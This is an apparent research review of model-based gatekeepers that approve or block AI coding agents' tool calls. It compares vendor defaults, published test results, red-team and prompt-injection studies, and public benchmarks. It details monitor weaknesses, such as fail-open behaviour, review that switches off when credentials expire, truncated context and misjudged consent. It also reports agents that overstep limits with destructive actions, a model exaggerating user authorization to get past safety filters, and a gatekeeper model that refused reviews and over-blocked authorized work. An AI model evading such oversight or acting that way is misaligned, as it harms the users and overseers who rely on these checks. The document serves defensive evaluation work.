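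Software for building agents can also reuse the main agent's model as the gatekeeper. Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.classifier* documents a ready-made risk check that decides which tool calls need a person's approval. The check uses the agent's own model unless the developer names another. If it misses a risky call, the person is not asked to approve it.

Using the main agent's model as the default gatekeeper is reasonable in some ways. The gatekeeper becomes more capable whenever the user upgrades the main agent, and a user who trusts a model to do the work has some reason to trust its judgment of commands. But a model that writes adequate code may not be good at recognizing overeager actions, and a user who keeps the default chooses one model for both jobs. The model also reviews its own actions, so it may miss the same mistakes it missed when it acted.

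### Tools that require the user to name a model

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from applications to model providers. It can have a second model score each request or response from 0 to 100 and block those that score below a threshold. This judge is a borderline gatekeeper because it reviews whole messages instead of individual actions, and the sample criteria are helpfulness and tone. According to LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* page, any chat model can be the judge. The page's example uses Claude Sonnet 5 to judge Claude Opus 5, and it gives no minimum or advice on how capable the judge should be.

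Like LangChain, LiteLLM doesn't silently replace the judge. It turns off retries and substitutes so that only the configured model gives verdicts. But if the judge fails or gives an unreadable answer, LiteLLM logs a warning and lets the message through. This makes a weak model's formatting errors much more dangerous than in Deep Agents Code. A gatekeeper whose reports are mostly unreadable, like Qwen3.5-9B in Jing and colleagues' test, would block nearly everything there, and the user would soon notice. In LiteLLM it would block almost nothing, and only the logs would show it. LiteLLM reduces the problem somewhat by accepting verdicts wrapped in formatting marks, which models often add.

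Cloudera, which sells data and AI software to large organizations, offers separate judges for the user's messages, the model's answers, tool calls and tool results. Its Tool Call Judge is a gatekeeper in the full sense. According to *LLM judge in Guardrails*, Cloudera lets customers use any model already set up in their workspace as a judge. It recommends a fast one for the Input Judge, which checks each new user message for injections, attempts to bypass the rules and off-topic requests. Cloudera gives no such advice for tool calls and doesn't state what happens if a judge returns no score.

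Scores make the choice of model harder to reason about. Cloudera's Tool Call Judge gives equal weight to whether a call is within the application's scope and whether its arguments are safe, and the default pass marks of the four judges range from 70 to 75. If the total is the weighted average, as the weights imply, a call with 45 for scope and 100 for safety gets

0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 100 = 72.5

and passes a mark of 70. This call would look harmless and go beyond what the application is supposed to do, which is the kind of action that a gatekeeper most needs to catch. A stricter model might give the same call 20 for scope, for a total of 60, and block it. The same pass mark can therefore be safe with one model and lax with another, and a customer who switches to a faster judge would have to set the mark again.

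`AutoModeMiddleware`, LangChain's component for building custom agents, raises the same problem. The gatekeeper estimates the probability that a tool call is risky or unauthorized, and the component blocks the call if the estimate is 0.5 or higher. Two models can rank the same calls in the same order but give them different probabilities, so that one blocks more calls than the other. Since version 1.5, LangChain has required developers to name the gatekeeper, so they can't get one by accident, as can happen in Deep Agents Code. Developers also have to list the tools whose calls the gatekeeper should review, and calls to any other tool run without review.

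### A recommendation based on tests

Dreadnode sells tools for offensive security, including agents that look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. Such an agent must stay within the agreed scope, because attacking a machine the client hasn't authorized may be a crime. Dreadnode's gatekeeper, AgentJudge, reviews every tool call, and the user has to specify which model it uses.

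Dreadnode's *AgentJudge* recommends specific models and gives test results for them. The results come from *ScopeJudge* (2026), which compared eight models on recorded agent runs in environments designed to tempt the agent to act out of scope. Experts had labeled about 5,000 of the tool calls in those runs.

| Gatekeeper | Context it receives | Recall | F1 | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
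| GLM-5.2 | User messages and earlier tool calls | 0.87 | 0.64 | $3.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | User messages only | 0.94 | 0.55 | $4.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | Everything | 0.86 | 0.66 | $6.01 |

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of blocked calls that were violations. If P is precision and R is recall, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so precision can be calculated from the published F1 and recall. It is about 51% for GLM-5.2 with the shorter context and 39% for Opus 4.8. For every 100 violations, GLM-5.2 would catch 87 and block about 85 permitted calls, while Opus 4.8 would catch 94 but block about 148 permitted calls.

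Dreadnode recommends GLM-5.2 for general use and Opus 4.8 where a missed violation would be serious. That is sensible, since no single minimum suits both cases. It also suggests GLM-5.2 with the whole transcript for teams that want high recall from an open-weight model. This makes less sense, because the same model catches slightly more violations with less context, at about half the price.

In the instructions around these recommendations, every sample command that names a gatekeeper uses Claude Haiku 4.5, which Dreadnode doesn't recommend in any of its three set-ups, and a user who copies the first command gets Haiku. The sample for users on a tight budget gives Haiku only the fixed rules and the proposed call, without any of the user's messages. *ScopeJudge* found that checking calls against a fixed policy is not enough to enforce scope and that the gatekeeper needs to know the user's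 request.

The model's context window also limits how much of the transcript AgentJudge can process. When the transcript is too long, the program drops the oldest messages but keeps the system message and the user's first message. If the user gave permission for a network in the first message and excluded one machine in a later one, a gatekeeper with a small window may keep the permission but lose the exclusion.

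By default, AgentJudge ends the agent's turn if the gatekeeper fails, though users can choose to let the call run instead. Whichever they choose, AgentJudge turns itself off for the rest of the session if the gatekeeper's credentials are rejected, for example because a key has expired. This avoids endless retries, but every later call runs without review. Deep Agents Code, by contrast, denies actions when a key has expired.

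### The rules compared

None of these tools has a documented list of approved gatekeepers that it enforces by default. In the table, "no floor" means the user must name a model, and the vendor neither recommends one nor sets a minimum for the tool-call gatekeeper. "Default only" means the tool supplies a default model but accepts others, except for goose, which always uses the main agent's model. "Not stated" means the documentation named above gives no rule.

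| Rule | Tool | Default or example gatekeeper | Advice on speed or cost | If the gatekeeper fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | LiteLLM | Example: Claude Sonnet 5 | None | Lets the message through |
| No floor | Cloudera | None | Fast model for the Input Judge | Not stated |
| No floor | LangChain's `AutoModeMiddleware` | Example: TypeSafeClassifier | None | Not stated |
| Recommended model | Dreadnode AgentJudge | Examples: Claude Haiku 4.5; recommended: GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 where cost matters | Ends the turn; rejected credentials turn review off |
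| Default only | Deep Agents Code | Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna or the main agent's model | Faster model if reviews time out | Denies, then asks the user |
| Default only | Hermes Agent | Main agent's model | Cheap, fast models for side jobs in general | Tries substitutes, ending with the main agent's model |
| Default only | Qwen Code | User's fast model, otherwise the main agent's | Uses the fast model first | Denies, then asks the user |
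| Default only | Strands Agents | Main agent's model | None | Not stated |
| Default only | goose | Main agent's model | None | Lets the call run |
| Enforced list | None | – | – | – |

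## How Anthropic and OpenAI tested their gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI each published test results for their gatekeepers in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic published a larger set in August. The results are good evidence that a language model can serve as a gatekeeper. They are much weaker evidence of how capable the model has to be, because nearly every test covers one gatekeeper in one configuration.

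### Anthropic's March test

For the launch of auto mode, Anthropic tested its gatekeeper, then Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions. It used 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work with Claude Code to measure how often the gatekeeper interrupts ordinary work. To measure what the gatekeeper misses, it collected 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. These attempts included sending sensitive files to an outside server and hiding a password in a web address.

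| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The last column shows what users get. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from actions an agent actually attempted while trying to help.

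The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, points out that Anthropic could have chosen a different balance between the two kinds of error. If Claude Code blocked everything that the quick check flags, it would miss far fewer overeager actions but would stop about one in twelve real calls. The miss rate therefore depends on the vendor's tuning as well as the model's ability. A weaker model might also reach a 17% miss rate if it blocked more harmless calls.

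### How much 52 cases can show

The set of overeager actions is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record and label it. If 17% means 9 misses in 52, a Wilson interval, which is a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, shows how uncertain the figure is. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

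(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which gives about 9% to 30%. A test of this size would struggle to separate two candidate gatekeepers, since a model with a true miss rate of 12% and one with 25% could both plausibly miss 9 of the 52. The same formula gives about 4% to 7% for the synthetic leaks, but this narrower range applies only to leaks like the ones Anthropic generated.

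The count of nine is itself a guess, because the 17% may be an average of several runs. The quick check's 6.6% could be an average too, since it doesn't match any whole number of misses in 52 cases (three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%). Anthropic doesn't explain the figure. Results can differ between runs. When Yang and colleagues put the same 24 unauthorized actions to Claude Code's gatekeeper three times, with the users' requests unchanged, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

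The interval also does not account for possible bias in how Anthropic built and used the set. Anthropic tuned the quick check on its real overeager actions and used its overeagerness test set to decide what information the gatekeeper should receive. The gatekeeper may therefore do worse on actions that were not used to design it. The set also lacks dangerous actions that employees overlooked, which may be harder for a model to catch too.

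### Errors about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gatekeeper identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent, such as a vague remark or earlier approval of a similar action. If there were only nine misses, "most" could mean as few as five. Anthropic tried to correct these mistakes by rewriting the prompt, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

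A more capable model might be better at judging whether a user has consented, but Anthropic describes trying only other prompts and inputs and gives no results for other models. Given Anthropic's diagnosis, any test of a cheaper gatekeeper should measure how well it judges consent. A much weaker model might also fail to recognize that a command is dangerous, which Sonnet 4.6 mostly got right.

### People as the baseline

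Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the gatekeeper replaces. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully read every prompt. Much of its later research concerns how many users read the prompts.

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in the March figures and 97% in the August figures. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when they are paying attention. Anthropic also found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad: 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such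 as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic then measured how well people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

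Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

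This is strong evidence that approval fatigue is real, though the testers had no project of their own to lose and may have been less careful than they would be at work. It is weaker evidence about the gatekeeper's judgment, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the test hardly covered the questions of consent that caused most of the misses in March. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the 1,053 sessions shared a few dozen, the 89% depends on far fewer separate judgments than it seems to. A gatekeeper that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

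The testers also did so poorly that a model could miss 80% of these commands and still do better. An organization could require only that a gatekeeper do better than people clicking through prompts, but that standard would allow much weaker gatekeepers than any Anthropic has shipped.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent did and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did harm rated 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity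 level.

This comparison includes real projects and real consequences, which the tester study did not. But users chose the mode, and those who chose auto mode may have done different work or used different models. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more minor problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones falls even if the gatekeeper prevents nothing. Anthropic does not report how many sessions there were or what share it flagged in each mode.

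Counts of blocked actions are hard to interpret too. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work" there. But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions already has a 10% chance of at least one false block:

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10

Gusto's figure could therefore consist mostly of useful blocks or mostly of mistakes. Individual cases are more convincing evidence that the gatekeeper can prevent serious damage, though they don't show how often it fails to. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster) and delete jobs that were training models on hundreds of GPUs.

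### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic also worked with two outside organizations, and both tests involved deliberate attacks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot with Anthropic. According to Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the testers inserted harmful steps into records of real coding sessions, ran existing benchmarks and attacked the gatekeeper interactively. Apollo describes the methods and open questions, but only Anthropic reports miss rates. Anthropic received one set of successful attacks and strengthened the gatekeeper against them, while Apollo withheld another set for a second test. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

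Holding back a set of attacks is the right design, because it tests whether the fixes work on attacks Anthropic couldn't prepare for. Anthropic made most of the improvement by giving the gatekeeper more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work. Some misses that might look like poor judgment can therefore come from missing facts, which a larger model would not supply. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. It doesn't report how the changes affected false blocks.

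Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the July 17 versions of Claude Code and Codex against prompt injections. The testers ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, for instance by leaking data or committing financial fraud.

| Product and main agent | Attack success without automatic review | With automatic review |
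|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code's perfect score is very weak evidence of how capable its gatekeeper is. If the 0.09% is an average over the three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. The main agents had resisted almost every attack on their own, so even a very weak gatekeeper could have scored zero or close to it.

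The test is more informative about OpenAI's gatekeeper. The percentages for Codex correspond to 137 successful attacks in 720 attempts without review and 42 with it, a reduction of about 69%. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, because Codex's Full Access mode turns off the sandbox as well as review. The comparison between the products is also weaker because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

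Because ten runs of the same scenario are not independent tests, the sample is the 72 scenarios. Zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% (roughly 3/72) on similar attacks, and this bound doesn't apply to different attacks. Before the results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", according to Simon Willison. On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that was not among the 72 scenarios. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack's variants each worked in three or four of five runs. Five runs are too few to establish a success rate, but these successes show that the true risk is not zero.

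Opus 5's system card, a document that Anthropic publishes about a model's abilities and risks, also reports a 0% attack success rate in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* notes that this figure holds only with auto mode on. Auto mode apparently stopped some of the attacks, but it includes the probe that warns the main agent about suspicious text, so the score doesn't isolate the gatekeeper's contribution.

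### OpenAI's April test

OpenAI tested its gatekeeper on real requests for usability and mainly on synthetic ones for safety, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues report these results for the version that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking:

| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | Approving what users had approved | 99.1% |
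| Synthetic overeager actions | Denying the action | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three categories | Denying the action | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | Denying the action | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | Rejecting at least one action in the run | 96.1% |

The 99.1% comes from a sample of OpenAI's internal sessions in March 2026 and measures how often the gatekeeper agreed with users' approvals, not how often it decided correctly. If OpenAI's staff approve prompts as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of the requests they approved were dangerous, and a perfect gatekeeper would score below 100%. The remaining 0.9% can't be treated as a false-block rate, since some of those denials may have been correct.

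OpenAI's headline recall of 99.3% on prompt injections covers attacks that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall drops to 90.2% when OpenAI adds the other categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. Recall on the added categories alone must be lower still. It would be about 81% if they made up half of the cases, but OpenAI doesn't publish their share.

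OpenAI says the gatekeeper allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. This is plausible, since the policy deliberately allows lower-risk actions, and it would mean the test labels were too strict for the policy. But researchers who already know the gatekeeper's decision may be inclined to accept its reasoning, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone judged how serious each case was before seeing the decision.

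OpenAI gives no sample sizes, so nobody outside the company can calculate the uncertainty in its results. With 100 overeager cases, a recall of 90.3% would have a 95% interval of about 83% to 95%. With 1,000 cases, the interval would be about 88% to 92%. OpenAI also reports that human and automated testers who deliberately attacked the system, a practice called red-teaming, found ways to mislead the gatekeeper into approving commands. It expects such cases to remain possible.

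### Why the companies' rates can't be ranked

On overeager actions, Anthropic's gatekeeper had a recall of 83% and OpenAI's had 90.3%. Anthropic's cases were real actions by Claude models, while OpenAI created its cases to cover unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Either set could be harder. Even if they were equally hard, the results would not clearly show that OpenAI's gatekeeper has higher recall, because the interval around Anthropic's result, about 70% to 91%, includes OpenAI's figure.

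Which company the false-block figures favor depends on which Codex actions are counted. Anthropic blocked 0.4% of real calls. OpenAI denied 0.9% of the requests that reached its gatekeeper, but only 0.07% of all Codex actions, because most stay in the sandbox and need no review. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 calls include those that fixed rules approve without a review, so the two companies' figures can't be put on the same basis.

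The results for data leaks and prompt injections aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic tested whether its gatekeeper recognizes outgoing leaks, which were often disguised. OpenAI's three categories include leaks but also attempts to run an attacker's code. OpenAI scored its 96.1% on MonitoringBench by another rule, counting a whole run as caught if the gatekeeper rejected at least one action, even if it would have allowed the others. Apollo also used MonitoringBench on Claude Code, but neither Apollo nor Anthropic has published a separate score for it.

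Changing the test can affect the results more than changing the product. Ji and colleagues found that Claude Code's gatekeeper missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed in their deliberately ambiguous tasks. They stress that this does not contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%. Of the companies' published tests, only the Trajectory Labs study, which Anthropic paid for, runs the same attacks on both products. It compares complete products, each with its own main agent.

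### What the tests leave open about weaker models

To find a capability floor, a vendor would have to test several models on the same actions with the same prompt and publish each model's errors. OpenAI appears to have run such tests, because it reports that more powerful models did better. It doesn't name the other models or give their scores, so readers can't tell whether the next model down is slightly worse or useless. Anthropic's closest published comparison is between its quick check and its slower review, which both ran on the same model.

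The gatekeepers have changed since then. Claude Code's default is now Sonnet 5, and Yang and colleagues found in November that Codex used GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have found that Luna matches the old gatekeeper, or it may have accepted more errors in return for speed or lower cost. The April results can't show which explanation is right because they are for a different model.

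Two later system cards from Anthropic cover prompt injection, but neither lists a comparison of candidate gatekeepers in its table of contents. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, has sections on prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers mostly the same topics.

The September card reports that, in rare cases, Mythos 5.1 got past safety filters or malfunctioning permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating the user's authorization. A gatekeeper that reads the main agent's explanations would have to recognize such exaggerations. Mythos 5.1 is more capable overall than Opus 5, but it accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily. Anthropic observed this when the model was acting as an assistant, so it may not apply to a gatekeeper with a strict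 policy. Still, it is a reason to test directly how well a gatekeeper handles such claims instead of inferring this from its general capability.

Yang and colleagues, who are outside researchers, tested replacing the gatekeepers in Claude Code and Codex with stronger models from the same companies. They recorded each product's review requests and sent them unchanged to the stronger model. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna missed 77 of 84 unauthorized actions and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol missed 82. Most of these actions broke rules that the user had never stated, so a more capable model had little basis for catching them.

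In Claude Code, replacing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5.5 reduced the misses from 10 to 1 in 24. But Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests for a slower review, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so the drop is not good evidence of greater capability. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134. This may be why Anthropic decided in October that an organization's setting for "Sonnet" could no longer make Opus 5.5 the gatekeeper. A cheaper gatekeeper could also look worse than it is if nobody has adapted the prompt and output format to it.

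## What public benchmarks measure about gatekeepers

Unlike the vendors' private tests, public benchmarks let outsiders compare models of their choice on the same actions. A developer could express the minimum capability as a score, for example by accepting only models that miss less than 10% of a benchmark's dangerous actions. But one guard model caught 89% of the dangerous actions in part of one benchmark and 9% of the harmful commands in another benchmark. A threshold therefore means little to a developer who doesn't know how researchers built the benchmark.

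### The parts of a benchmark

A gatekeeper benchmark starts with a set of actions. To collect them, researchers can record what agents do on ordinary tasks, plant attacks for the agents to run into, or have a model propose something dangerous. People can then label which actions the gatekeeper should block, or a program can do so by comparing each action's targets with an answer key. The researchers also choose what the gatekeeper sees, which may be the command alone or the whole conversation with every tool output.

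Benchmarks also differ in what they score. Some compare each of the gatekeeper's verdicts with a label, which makes it easy to test many models on the same actions. Others let an agent attempt the whole task under the gatekeeper's supervision and then check for damage. This second method also captures what happens after a block, when the agent may find a safe route or do the same harm another way, but the result depends on the main agent as well as the gatekeeper.

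*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, which scores single decisions. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses both methods. AmPermBench is the set of requests that Ji and colleagues wrote for their stress test of Claude Code. *Shall We Approve?* uses an existing benchmark, SABER, and adds a new one, YoloFS-Ext.

| Benchmark | Size | Basis of the labels | What the gatekeeper sees | What it scores |
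|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench | 7,188 test steps | Annotation rules for each source dataset | Request, history with tool outputs, tool descriptions | Single decisions |
| OSGuard, actions | 324 actions | Human judgment | Request, current screen, action | Single decisions |
| OSGuard, tasks | 45 tasks | Program that checks the final state | Same as above | Final harm |
| AmPermBench | 128 requests | Answer key, applied by a model | Whatever the tool supplies | Mainly single decisions |
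| SABER | 682 tasks | Fixed rules and a model | Depends on the system | Final harm |
| YoloFS-Ext | 204 tasks | Program that checks the files | Depends on the system | Final harm and false blocks |

Some benchmarks with similar names test something else. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails that are fixed rules for catching incorrect tool calls, so its results set no minimum capability for a gatekeeper model.

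### TS-Bench: how to count an uncertain answer

TS-Bench, from January 2026, draws on four older datasets in which agents receive malicious requests or prompt injections. Mou and colleagues labeled each step as safe, controversial or unsafe. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter guard model, TS-Guard, and compared it with models such as GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3-8B. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't measure what current general models can do.

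Many of the tested models give only two answers, so the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The effect of the mode is clearest on the 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. None of these steps has a controversial label, so the mode affects only how the gatekeeper's own answers count. The rates below follow from the published accuracy and recall.

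| Gatekeeper | "Controversial" counts as | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | Block | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| TS-Guard | Approval | 47.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Block | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Approval | 0.9% | 21% |

A developer who required a miss rate below 20% would accept TS-Guard in strict mode and reject it in loose mode. TS-Guard has a higher F1 score than GPT-4o in strict mode (0.86 to 0.57), but a lower one in loose mode (0.68 to 0.79).

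TS-Guard also had an advantage on the largest part of the benchmark, which comes from a dataset called ASB. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard on three of ASB's ten subject areas and tested it on the other seven, where it reached 95% accuracy and GPT-4o came second with 66%. They checked that the test cases were not near-copies of the training cases, but both followed the same attack patterns, so the test was harder for a general model that had never seen such attacks.

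### OSGuard: from good decisions to safe tasks

OSGuard tests gatekeepers for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing. People labeled its 324 actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, using the same information the gatekeeper receives. This makes it a fair test of judgment, because no correct answer depends on a fact the gatekeeper can't see.

The best of the three general models tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labeled 79.9% of the actions correctly. GPT 5.1 got 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60.2%. All three models are from the second half of 2025 and are several generations old.

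These accuracy figures differ from miss rates because a gatekeeper that calls an unsafe action "unrelated" gets the label wrong but still blocks the action. Accuracy also depends on the mix of actions. A gatekeeper that approved everything would score 25% here, because only 80 of the 324 actions are allowed, but close to 100% on real traffic, where almost everything is harmless.

Gemini's overall score also combines very different results on different kinds of cases. The model judged every action from ordinary desktop tasks correctly, but only half of the 58 actions from tasks that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had modified to include a trap. Approving all 58 would have scored 53%. In one modified task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history. Deleting all the browsing history is quicker and looks like progress, but it would also remove other entries that the researchers added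 and that should stay.

The researchers then ran 45 such tasks from start to finish with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main agent. Without a gatekeeper, the agent completed 28 safely and caused damage in 17. With Gemini as gatekeeper, the agent again completed 28 safely, but caused damage in 15 and ran out of retries in two. The gatekeeper made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. A difference of two tasks in 45 could easily be chance, and there is no sign that Gemini's good overall accuracy made whole tasks much safer.

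What the tool does after a block also affects benchmark results. Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard on AgentDojo in two set-ups, with GPT-4o as the main agent. Without a gatekeeper, 56% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 27% of users' tasks. Both set-ups cut successful attacks to about 1%. One set-up, which also filtered inputs, ended the task when it detected an attack, and the agent completed 21% of tasks. The other returned TS-Guard's explanation to the agent and let it try again, and the agent completed 43%.

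### The stress test of auto mode

In April 2026, Ji and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests whose limits were deliberately unclear. Their 128 requests cover four jobs: deleting old branches, canceling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Within each job, the requests vary in three ways:

- The wording ranges from a direct command to a hint that something "could use attention".
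- The request covers anything from one named item to a whole range of tickets.
- The items belong either to a low-risk area, such as a development queue, or to a high-risk one, such as production.

An answer key lists the items the agent may change. With Sonnet 4.6 as the main agent, the runs produced 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus labeled each one by comparing it with the key. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

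| Actions counted | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115/142 = 81.0% | 22/111 = 19.8% |
| The 160 that the gatekeeper reviewed | 64/91 = 70.3% | 22/69 = 31.9% |

The first row includes edits to project files, which skip the gatekeeper. The second row is more relevant to the choice of model. The gatekeeper blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorized ones, so on these requests it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Yang and colleagues ran the same requests in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, whose gatekeepers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorized actions, respectively. None blocked unauthorized actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

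In Ji and colleagues' test, the gatekeeper became more cautious when danger was visible. Its miss rate fell from 88% in the low-risk area to 75% in the high-risk area, but its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. It blocked more overall without getting much better at identifying which items the user meant.

Yang and colleagues found that many of the labels depend on rules that nobody gave the gatekeeper. Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. But for the broadest requests, they changed "my stale jobs" to "the stale jobs", while the key still allowed the agent to cancel only the user's own jobs. A gatekeeper that takes such a request literally will approve actions that the key forbids.

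To separate the effect of missing rules from that of missing facts, Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same recorded actions from the three products and pooled the results:

| What the gatekeeper received | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Original request and commands | 58% |
| The same, with tool outputs | 62% |
| Request with the rules stated, and commands | 9% |
| The same, with tool outputs | 2% |

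Tool outputs alone didn't help, because a gatekeeper can't use information about who owns a job without a rule about ownership. For some actions, the rule alone didn't help either. A command that cancels a job may contain only the job's number, so a gatekeeper with a rule protecting other people's jobs can't determine whose job it is. The models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations with the rules alone and 4% with both the rules and the tool outputs.

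### One command and two Makefiles

With shell commands, the missing fact is often what the command will do. `make clean` conventionally deletes the files an earlier build produced, but a file in the project called the Makefile determines what it actually deletes. *Shall We Approve?* gives an example with two projects. In both, the user asks the agent to remove the build files and compile again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The Makefile in project A deletes the source code and the Git history, while the one in project B deletes only the build folder.

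A gatekeeper that sees only the request and the command receives the same text in both cases. Suppose it blocks this text with probability q. Its miss rate in project A is then 1 − q and its false-block rate in project B is q, so

miss rate + false-block rate = (1 − q) + q = 1.

A different model may have a different q, but the sum stays at 1, so even the strongest model available can do no better here than random guessing.

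YoloFS-Ext consists of 102 pairs of tasks, one dangerous and one safe. In the dangerous task, a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. The safe task has the same request, command and files, except that the tool is harmless, so blocking it is always a mistake. A program checks the files afterwards to see whether anything was lost.

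The results fit the equation. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 3.9% of the twins. Both rates were 8.8% for TS-Guard and 2.0% for CARE, a checker based mostly on fixed rules. An agent can look inside the tool before running it, and some gatekeepers would then see what it found, but this evidently made little difference.

These tasks are easy with enough information. To check their labels, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each tool's full code and a list of the file changes it had caused. Neither model made a mistake in 1,224 judgments.

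### How CAPER supplies the missing evidence

*Shall We Approve?* proposes a system called CAPER, which runs a command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works, with the network turned off.
2. It runs the proposed command there and records what the command reads, changes and tries to contact. The main agent doesn't see the output yet.
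3. It reduces the record to a short report of files changed, passwords or keys read, connections attempted and text printed. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
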